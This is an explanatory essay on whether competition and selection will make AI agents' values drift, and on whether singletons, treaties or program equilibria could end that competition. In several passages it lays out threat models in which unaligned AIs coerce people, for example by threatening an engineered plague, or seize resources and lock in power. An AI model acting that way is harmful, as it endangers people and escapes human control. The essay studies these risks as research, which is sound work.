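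The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win, but both players cannot win the same game.

Christiano stated the assumption because an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, depends on it. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AIs, so people should end up with 99% of the influence.

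He thought the assumption could fail in many ways, and regarded the difficulty of alignment as the most important. If people can build powerful AIs but cannot choose their goals, then building one is a good strategy only for somebody who wants whatever such AIs happen to want. Several of his other exceptions would remain even if alignment were easy:

- People are fragile. An AI that doesn't care about them can threaten to release an engineered plague, and they have no equivalent threat to make in return.
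- People are open to persuasion. If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, a rival can capture its resources by changing the owner's mind.
- Threats can favour a minority. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this, because it has far more to lose.

He also considered people who care less about the long run than their rivals do. They would lose influence, but he expected this to give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage and leave the rest of the argument intact. A one-time loss might cut an agent's share from a half to a third and leave it there, while a permanent gap in growth rates eventually reduces the share to almost nothing.

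Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision theory, objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential. People might wish, on reflection, that they had cared far more about the long run. Dai also saw a conflict between competitiveness and corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to accept correction and respect what its user wants now. A corrigible AI may have to respect its user's mistakes and cannot easily copy a strategy too subtle for the user to understand.

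Christiano replied that users need not give detailed orders. They could just tell the AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of it. Dai thought this was much broader than the short-term preferences in Christiano's earlier writing, which were about things like scheduling an appointment. Christiano answered that he had meant what users would prefer on reflection. An AI that worked from those preferences could use strategies its user would never have thought of, but the user would have to trust its judgement about them.

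Christiano accepted one further exception. Even if aligning AI is possible, some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Does having a goal slow an agent down?

Other writers think selection would act on goals even among excellent planners. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argues that an agent in varied and changing environments would do better to represent this goal directly than to rely, as people do now, on a mess of habits and desires.

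Hanson expects this under any kind of government. If a democracy decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it, and under an autocrat it will favour those who please the autocrat. He sees no way to prevent this except stopping evolution, which he thinks would sacrifice too much. In a later addition he allows that there may be many equilibria, in some of which maximising reproduction also happens to serve other values, though such an arrangement might not last.

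Hanson and Christiano largely agree about how competitive agents will behave, but disagree about whether such agents must want descendants as an end or can want them as a means. While the competition continues, nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by their growth. The difference appears when one of them stops growing and uses its resources for something else. If the competition never ends, an agent that does this falls behind, and if an agent never does it, its other values have no effect. Christiano's argument therefore requires the competition to end, or at least a time when agents can use their resources for other things without falling behind.

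Competition to settle space may eventually end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance are permanently out of reach. An agent could compete as hard as any other until it had claimed its last galaxy, and only then start to build what it wanted.

A more radical view is that any goal beyond survival is a burden. This view challenges the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. According to *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an AI that didn't spend resources making useless paperclips would become better at existing than one that did, and would eventually replace it. On this view, an AI's initial goal is as unstable as a pencil balanced on its point. Christiano's answer is that a sensible paperclip maker would not make any paperclips until it had won the competition.

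*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a paperclip maker could pursue science and computing power for as long as it needed them. But it argues that the agent would also have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would have no such concept to preserve, so it might win if competition were intense enough.

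An agent can postpone part of this work, though. It doesn't have to settle exactly what counts as a paperclip until it starts to make them. Until then, it can store the original definition and concentrate on physics, but it must make sure that the agents who finally read the definition still want to follow it.

The essay doesn't estimate the size of the burden or show that selection always rewards intelligence. As one commenter pointed out, ants are very successful without much intelligence, and a world where copying is easy might favour huge numbers of small, fast-changing agents. The essay also concedes that an agent with a crude goal might win early and stop others from competing, although it would then have to keep thinking hard to stay in power.

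### Values whose costs cannot wait

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk given in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still lose out if people completely solved the problem of making AIs pursue human values. He set aside another familiar worry, that human labour will become uncompetitive, which he considers almost certain in the long run. Even then, human values could compete if capable AIs worked to promote them. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children are acting on their own values, even though the guard does the work.

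He distinguishes two kinds of contest. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because the other does, and both would rather spend the money on something else. An agreement to stop would benefit everyone, so he is fairly optimistic that better technology for making commitments will prevent many such races. In other contests, one side wins because of what it values and has no wish to stop. He thinks people often confuse the two.

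His main example of the second kind is an agent with locust-like values, which prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would hate to do this, because it could have turned the galaxy into paperclips. Two paperclip makers in such a race would gladly agree to slow down. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies.

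Other agents could copy the locusts' strategy of burning resources for speed, up to a point. Whatever an agent wants to do with galaxies, it gains by burning one to win two that a rival would otherwise have taken. The strategy is no longer worth copying only when the burning uses up more than it gains. Nobody knows the physics of space travel well enough to say how much faster the locusts could expand by burning beyond that point.

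Carlsmith also gives less exotic examples. Moral constraints leave an agent with fewer options than an unscrupulous rival has, as Hendrycks also argued. The most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or suffering, in which case a good agent that used it would create what it wants to prevent. An agent that cares about living people has to keep them alive, which takes resources and gives its enemies something to threaten. A less reflective agent can save time by never asking whether its plans are wrong, even if the answer would horrify it.

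An agent can't put off these sacrifices until the race is over. It can wait a thousand years to build a concert hall, but if it postpones honesty, it is dishonest in the meantime, and if it postpones protecting people who are alive now, they go unprotected. Christiano's argument therefore works much better for values about the final state of the world than for values about how agents behave on the way there.

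Carlsmith admitted that choosing competitors from the space of all possible values made his argument a little easier. For almost any set of values, one can imagine a rival that would beat it, but nobody may ever build that rival. A questioner added that agents with bad values can have inconvenient scruples too. Carlsmith agreed, but still thought the worry about moral constraints was serious, because pursuing good ends may require a lot of ruthlessness.

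Locusts could also emerge without anyone deliberately building one. Agents that start to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and selection can then push a population in that direction through many agents that are only partly locusts. Carlsmith noted, however, that there may be no single ranking of which values are most competitive. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, and there may similarly be no one set of values that wins everywhere.

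He was also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would need spaceships and probably great intelligence, so their world would contain plenty of consciousness if consciousness comes with intelligence. He was more doubtful that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive. He compared such a future to nature today, which some people find wonderful and others appalling.

### Whether space favours defenders

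A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was overestimating the danger. The commenter saw perhaps an 80% chance that space combat favours defenders, so leaving locusts entirely free to compete would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter reasoned that distances in space are vast and attacks take a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a star system first may be able to hold it with a small part of its resources. Agents with other values could then keep what they had and use it as they liked.

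Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident of this, and he seemed surprised. The 80% is one person's guess about weapons that nobody has built. The same commenter added that if physics allows vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached, then an agent with few resources could ruin the universe for everyone. The commenter also warned that a race to launch probes could favour agents that don't stop to reflect.

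Strong defences also protect only what an agent already holds, and they would protect the locusts' holdings just as well, so much depends on who arrives first. Suppose two civilisations start ten light-years apart and expand in straight lines at steady speeds. If one is 1% faster, the slower one arrives first only within a ball about 1,000 light-years across, which is a tiny part of our galaxy. If both travel at close to the speed of light, neither can be 1% faster than the other, but even a 0.1% difference in speed would leave the slower one with a ball only about 10,000 light-years across. If the difference were one part in a trillion, the ball would be larger than the whole region that either could ever reach, so they would divide that region almost evenly.

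For defence to settle the matter, then, the locusts must also be unable to buy more than a minute advantage in speed.

### The cost of staying the same

Carlsmith lists one more advantage, which bears directly on agents that try to escape value drift. Some agents may not mind if their successors want something different, so they save the resources that other agents use to prevent it. Selection can therefore act against goal preservation itself.

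Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn 5% a period. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends a tenth of its earnings checking its successors and so grows at 4.5%. The ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of 1.05/1.045 each period, so the first holds 90% of the total after about 460 periods.

A patient agent can avoid most such losses by postponing its spending, but it cannot postpone checking that its successors share its goal. If it skips the checks for 460 periods, its successors may no longer share that goal, and they will own the resources and have no reason to give them back.

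Spending on checks can still be right for the agent that does it. Suppose that without checks, 1% of a lineage's wealth passes each period to successors that have lost the original goal and never regain it. The wealth still serving that goal would then grow at about 3.95%, compared with 4.5% under perfect checking. At these growth rates, perfect checking is worth a tenth of earnings whenever it prevents a loss of more than about 0.48% a period. So a sensible agent that cares about its goal will pay for checks, and its wealth will grow more slowly than that of an agent that doesn't care.

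By the time the unchecked lineage wins, after 460 periods of 1% losses, only about 1% of its wealth still serves its original goal. Nearly all the wealth in the world then belongs to agents whose values neither of the original two agents held.

This cost also weakens the earlier argument that lineages will eventually settle on goals they protect, because that argument assumed that all lineages grow at the same rate. If protection costs a tenth of earnings, and one in 10,000 unprotected lineages acquires a protected goal each period, the protected lineages level off at about 2% of all wealth because the unprotected ones grow faster.

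The careful agent does much better if the cost of checking doesn't rise with its wealth. Suppose both agents start with 100 units, and the careful one pays a flat half-unit each period, a tenth of its initial earnings. The payment becomes trivial as the agent grows richer, and its share of their combined wealth settles at about 47% instead of falling towards zero. Exact copying makes a flat cost more realistic, because an agent can examine one successor thoroughly and then run a million copies of it. But an agent that redesigns its successors often must also examine them often, and copies that learn different things on the job each need watching.

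Shared goals also save money. If an agent's copies all want the same outcome, they don't need to audit one another, negotiate contracts or keep reserves in case of betrayal. An agent may not care if its successors' values drift, but successors with different goals will have to bargain or fight with one another. If this friction takes 15% of the careless lineage's earnings, that lineage grows at only 4.25%. The careful agent, which still spends a tenth of its earnings on checking, then grows faster and holds 90% of the total after about 917 periods. The two grow equally fast when friction costs as much as checking.

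But exact copies don't automatically trust one another. If each copy of an agent wants to make itself rich, their goals are identical in one sense, but each wants the money to go to a different agent. Copies can save resources by trusting one another only if they share a goal about the world, such as preserving a forest, that all of them can serve at once.

Locusts can gain the same benefits from trust if each of them wants growth for locusts in general. Their goal may also be easier to check, because it is easier to measure how fast a successor grows than how just it is. Trust therefore favours lineages whose goals stay the same, whether or not those goals are worth keeping, and it may favour crude goals.

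### When values affect growth

Selection does not favour one goal over another if the agents holding them can postpone acting on them, use the same methods in the meantime, and keep their successors loyal with about the same effort. An agent that wants cathedrals in a billion years can compete on equal terms with one that wants paperclips. Christiano is right about such agents, provided that the competition eventually ends.

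Values affect growth when they restrict what an agent may do during the race for resources, or when they require it to look after something vulnerable. Many of the things people care about most, such as honesty and the safety of those now alive, have these effects, so gathering resources first and being good later would give up part of what people want. Values also affect growth when a rival wants the race for its own sake.

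How much they would lose depends on the size of the disadvantage and how long the contest lasts. If the contest in the first checking example ended after 50 periods instead of 460, the careful agent would still hold about 44% of everything.

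## Whether agents can agree to end the competition

Agents that expect to lose ground because of their values have a reason to end the competition early. Huxley's gardener could end it because he controlled the whole plot. Rival AI agents, or the states and firms that own them, would have to agree among themselves or submit to somebody strong enough to impose terms. If they did, premise 4 of the argument for value drift (that nobody stops the competition) would be false. An agreement could also keep agents with some values from gaining share over agents with others, which exact copying cannot do.

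### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined a society of human minds that run as software and copy themselves freely. To stay competitive, they hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their decisions about their own lives. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves lose out to more efficient ones. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery.

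Bostrom considered two ways to protect minds that still have experiences and hobbies. The first is to prevent fitter rivals from arising. He thought this hopeless, because learning and new combinations of modules would produce such rivals even if copying were perfect, and because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply faster. The second is to change what makes an agent fit, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising those minds.

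A region cannot safely do this alone. Suppose it uses taxes and subsidies to keep its mix of values constant, and grows more slowly than its neighbour as a result. The policy stops selection among its own citizens, but selection between regions will eventually make it irrelevant. Its rulers might foresee this and drop the policy long before then.

Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A moral code might also qualify if its followers favoured one another and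 could detect cheats, since everyone else would then have a selfish reason to adopt it.

He thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because political organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nations and alliances. Assadi describes the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition would still shape most of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

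### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi lists three conditions that could each prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Independent powers could coordinate closely enough to ban them without a government.
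- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals.

His example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. On a larger scale, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although no world authority could have forced them to.

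Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers, so he and Assadi disagree less about the first two conditions than it seems. Assadi adds the defensive advantage, which would let competitors survive without forcing anyone to keep up.

Assadi turns the list into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chance that no world government arises, the chance that strong coordination then fails too, and the chance that defenders then also get no lasting advantage. If each chance is one half (an invented figure), the bound is 12.5%. Three equal chances would have to be about 21% or less to bring it below 1%. Assadi concludes that only someone with quite confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. He also suggests reducing the figure by the chance that people go extinct or lose control to AI first, so a 20%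 chance of that would cut 12.5% to 10%.

The calculation is a lower bound only if drift is certain once all three conditions fail, as Assadi acknowledges. But drift might not follow, because patient agents with different goals may behave alike while they compete, leaving no differences in behavior for selection to act on. Technology may also change too fast for any one set of practices to take over, which Assadi thinks has been true of recent history. If drift had only a 40% chance of following, the 12.5% would fall to 5%. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a world government arises but fails to prevent drift. If a world government had a 50% chance of arising and then failed to prevent drift a fifth of the time, the probability of drift would rise by 10 percentage points.

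### What a defensive advantage would protect

Before ships could reach them, people on remote islands such as the Andamans could ignore the farmers who were displacing hunter-gatherers like them elsewhere. Assadi suggests that distance may one day protect groups in space in the same way. Patient groups could then act on the values they had postponed pursuing.

Past defensive advantages didn't last. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that attackers eventually overcame castles and trenches. He thinks space might be different, and that the race to claim star systems might be short. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If he is right, a defensive advantage would end the competition by locking in its result, including any changes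 selection had already made to the competitors.

It also wouldn't stop a group's share of resources from shrinking while some were still unclaimed. Bostrom distinguishes agents that lose their resources and die out from agents that keep what they have while faster-growing rivals take everything else. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because those agents could have done a lot of good with the rest.

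### Copies that share a goal

If the world cannot rely on defence, it needs agreement, and AI agents may have some advantages over people in reaching it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examines emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

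Shulman expected such groups to be extremely productive. They could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short job came up, and delete the copy afterwards. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another copy would carry on, whereas a worker who cared about its own survival would object. Frequent deletion also leaves copies no time to develop different values. A government could therefore staff its army, police and civil service with copies that all want the same thing.

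These groups would also be dangerous opponents. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For ordinary individuals, an attack would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could treat the same loss as a routine round of deletions and rebuild on captured hardware. Competition would therefore favour superorganisms, unless some form of global governance prevented it.

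The same loyalty could help rivals enforce a treaty. In Shulman's scheme, two distrustful states form a joint inspection team with copies from each side. The team works inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and each member can raise the alarm independently. Its messages are short and public, so nobody can hide military secrets in them. After the inspection, the inspectors are reset to versions saved beforehand and forget what they saw, so a state can let them in without revealing its defences to its rival. Shulman thought many superorganisms could combine in this way into a singleton.

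Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Teams and firms manage it better than nations do. As copies specialise in different jobs, their values may change along with their skills. A group that avoids this by always copying one template may end up with workers who are mediocre at everything. Hanson thought that contracts, property rights and trade would bring most of the same gains more easily, especially since a copy could agree to the terms of its life before that life began.

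Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one superorganism will absorb the economy, but weaker against the inspection scheme, which needs only a few identical inspectors working for short periods. His alternative also relies on somebody to enforce the contracts, and the largest powers have nobody above them to do it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents with different goals might still trust each other if each could see how the other makes decisions. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents each choose once between restraining their growth (cooperating) and growing as fast as they can (defecting). If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each gains 1 by defecting, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 2.

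In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of IsMeBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two IsMeBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's IsMeBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

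Adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of IsMeBot makes both copies defect, because the two programs no longer match. Agents that two developers wrote separately would have no chance of cooperating this way.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced matching with proof. A program called FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and if not, it defects. You might expect two FairBots to get stuck, since each cooperates only if the other will. But they cooperate, because of the theorem of Löb's that made it so hard for an agent to trust its successor:

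1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this much.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this much can also prove *P*.
4. So a proof of *P* exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The last step assumes that the proof system proves only true statements, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit. Under that assumption, FairBot is also safe against a program that always defects, because it cannot prove that the program will cooperate and so defects too. Comments in the code no longer matter, because FairBot's choice depends on what it can prove about its opponent's actions.

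Small changes to the logic matter a great deal, though. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If there were a proof that the program defects against its copy, the program would find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof must exist. Two well-meaning designers could easily choose this version by mistake.

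Researchers can now check such results by computer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome for every pair in a library of eight programs, and an AI agent wrote some of the proofs. Language models can also play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models wrote Python programs that received the opponent's code as input, and some of these programs analysed that code and adapted to it. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

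Assadi doubts that AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly, because if they resemble today's models on a larger scale, reading their code may reveal little more than a brain scan would. *Math for AI safety* (2026) therefore treats the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. An agent could hand a decision to a short Python program, which is much easier to read than the model that wrote it, but a rival would still need to know that the program controlled the agent's factories and weapons.

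### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Agents that cannot verify each other's intentions might instead build a third agent together. The Forethought report on lock-in suggests that parties with different values could design an AI system to pursue a compromise between them and give it enough military power to enforce it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's future intentions.

MacAskill describes how this would work within one country. Its leaders train an AI system to understand a constitution and want it enforced. They ensure that every military and police AI obeys the constitution and accepts that system's judgement in disputes, and they check the system's successors against a stored original. Two countries could do the same with a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks better methods for understanding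 how AI systems work internally would make this possible in principle, and that both sides might want such treaties to avoid the waste of war.

Agents might even reach such an arrangement by fighting. Bostrom points out that if agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, rival coalitions would compete for their support when war broke out. Some of the less competitive agents could then join the winning side on good terms, and the winners could not abandon them later. He regarded this as a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton, but it shows that inefficient agents needn't lose everything in a conflict.

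### Why the parties might not reach agreement

Even rational agents can fail to make a deal because they know different things. Suppose two powers dispute 100 units of resources, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If both know that the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the weaker side expects 30. Any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose the stronger side has a secret weapon and puts its chance at 80%, while its rival thinks the chances are even. The stronger side will accept no less than 70 and its rival no less than 40. Together that is more than the 100 units available, so they fight.

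The stronger side could reveal the weapon, but that might help its rival counter it. For example, Assadi says the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might solve some of these problems. But he also warns that technology may help deceivers more.

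If the two sides agree on a split, the stronger one may use its 60 units to grow stronger and then demand the rest. To prevent this, both sides could deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. This works for disputes over fishing or emissions, but if the winner could control the entire long-run future, it is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to deter cheating.

A jointly built enforcer avoids the problem of deposits only if neither side can sabotage it. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards harmful code that looks innocent, asked programmers to subvert a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program appeared to check correctly whether an object was a warhead, but in a real inspection it changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling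 fake warheads. Assadi reports that a language designed for formal proofs might have blocked the trick, but that the two sides could still misunderstand what they had written. AI systems that write proofs should make checking easier, but they won't help if the treaty is badly specified, or if one side has hidden behaviour that betrays the other inside a neural network that nobody can read.

Agents with locust-like values would refuse any agreement. Other agents would have to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or keep them too weak to matter. Carlsmith mentions limits on reproduction, space colonisation and military growth, and finds the prospect scary.

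A treaty also has to bind nearly everyone. If the reinvestors in the earlier example refused to join, the others could not slow their rise just by agreeing to stop competing with one another. The others would also have to use their power against the reinvestors while they still had it.

### Selection inside the coalition, and before it forms

Agents in a coalition without external rivals still compete with one another. Members may grow at different rates, and officials who care most about power may win the promotions. Bostrom therefore thought that a singleton would have to regulate its own population, for instance by taxing some types of agent more than others and banning the most dangerous ones.

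Distance makes this harder, since a rebellious colony thousands of light years away could grow for a long time before anyone arrived to stop it. Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its descendants must have the same desire. As technology improved, the law would require increasingly thorough checks on each new generation. If the chance of failure were 1% in the first generation and halved with each generation after that, the chance of any failure along a line of descent would stay below 2%, however long the line. If it stayed at 1%, failure would be almost certain within a thousand generations.

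This would stop risks from adding up, but only if the checks keep improving faster than the colonisers get harder to check. More broadly, Carlsmith is unsure what it would mean to shut down all selection, since it acts on many things at once, including ideas and habits within a single mind. He also doesn't want to shut it all down if the result is a world where nobody explores or learns.

The parties may also change before they reach an agreement. Shulman argues that competition could force everyone to adopt a modification that makes emulations more productive but carries some risk of changing their values. By the time the survivors agreed to stop competing, people might not recognise anything of value in them, and a treaty would then protect the wrong things. He suggested carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations so that whoever eventually made the agreement would still have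 good values. How much this matters depends on how long the agreement takes. If the world had frozen everyone's share after the reinvestors' first 50 years of growth, the reinvestors would hold only about 1.6% of its wealth.

### Hanson's objections to lock-in

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argued that AI could soon let some group lock in its values indefinitely. Hanson disputed this in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thought the book conflated two quite different routes to fixed values. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, no one takes over, and competition in a stable universe eventually makes the fittest values the most common.

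Hanson thinks a takeover would require much more than immortality. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, but it rots as programmers patch it and the systems around it change. An immortal agent may also have immortal rivals. The only scenario he found in the book that might produce a takeover is a single AI improving itself so quickly that it outpaces everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that. Even after a takeover, he expects whoever ruled the Earth to face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

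His comparison with firms and software is useful as a warning, but people usually don't try very hard to keep either the same. A firm replaces its staff with people who have their own ambitions, and programmers change software because they want it to do something new. An institution that kept its original AI system and consulted it could resist change in ways that no firm has been able to. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, because any agent's goals are hard to preserve.

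The Forethought report, which appeared two months after Hanson's review, describes how competition could end without a sudden takeover. Most of the world's powers could agree to set up a lasting institution and make it more stable over time. MacAskill later made a similar argument about a government that could at first secure its power for only ten years. It could use those years to find ways to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He still expects rapid AI progress to put one country or alliance far ahead, so he and Hanson still disagree on that point.

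The report accepts that aliens could eventually bring competition back, but argues that this isn't urgent. It cites a model in which people probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions that favour aliens, so values could stay fixed for millions of years before then. The first meeting might not change anything if defenders have the advantage in space. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that controlled all the nearby ones would never meet a rival again.

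Until then, aliens are a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop drift for good. A world government isn't a singleton by Bostrom's definition if an alien civilisation is within reach. His argument about regions would then apply to whole civilisations, and one that had restrained its growth for a billion years might meet one that hadn't. MacAskill himself estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did so first.

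### The price of stopping competition

Enforcement could require a lot of surveillance. In the most extreme case the Forethought report considers, a dominant institution assigns one loyal AI system to watch each person. The report estimated that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and it expected the price to fall. It also concluded that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building rival armies, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. If its own AI systems were stable only because they were less advanced, it might also have to ban more advanced ones.

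Such a power could also do great harm. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere that does better. Bostrom notes that none of these corrections would work on a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders could stay in power by avoiding all change, which is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

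AI might remove even the need for repression, because MacAskill expects that a dictator who could design the population would make it loyal. He also thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator might reflect and improve, but moral progress often comes from having to defend your views to people who reject them, and nobody could force a dictator to do that.

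Hanson fears central power more than competition. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they will converge much faster if people empower a central body to regulate competition. He thinks many people favour such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and suspect those values would lose. He is also unconvinced by MacAskill's hope for a long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which a secure civilisation works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, and thinks any body strong enough to organise the long reflection could lock in its own views instead.

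MacAskill wants to prevent both outcomes. In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill accepts that people must lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else. He calls this the lock-in paradox. The Forethought report similarly suggests that an institution could resist all changes except those made through approved routes such as voting or moral reflection. Hanson's worry applies here too, because whoever controls the voting rules, or decides what counts as reflection, has most of the power.

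Carlsmith favours constraint, though with obvious reluctance. He thinks unrestrained competition might turn out all right, but that the risk of a terrible outcome is too high to allow it. He believes the best futures would require people to restrain at least the agents with locust-like values. He compares the people who would do this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. He also worries that people who argue for central control tend to picture their favourite version of it but get a different one.

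Much of this disagreement is about permanent agreements, but agreements can also be temporary. MacAskill says that some AI-enforced treaties would probably be desirable even if they lasted only for a limited time. If growth rates differ by a percentage point a year, a treaty could lapse for decades while people argued about its terms, and the balance of power would hardly change. But a type with a 50% advantage per generation needs only about 12 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, as in the earlier example. A software generation might last a few days, so all of that growth could happen during a two-month lapse.
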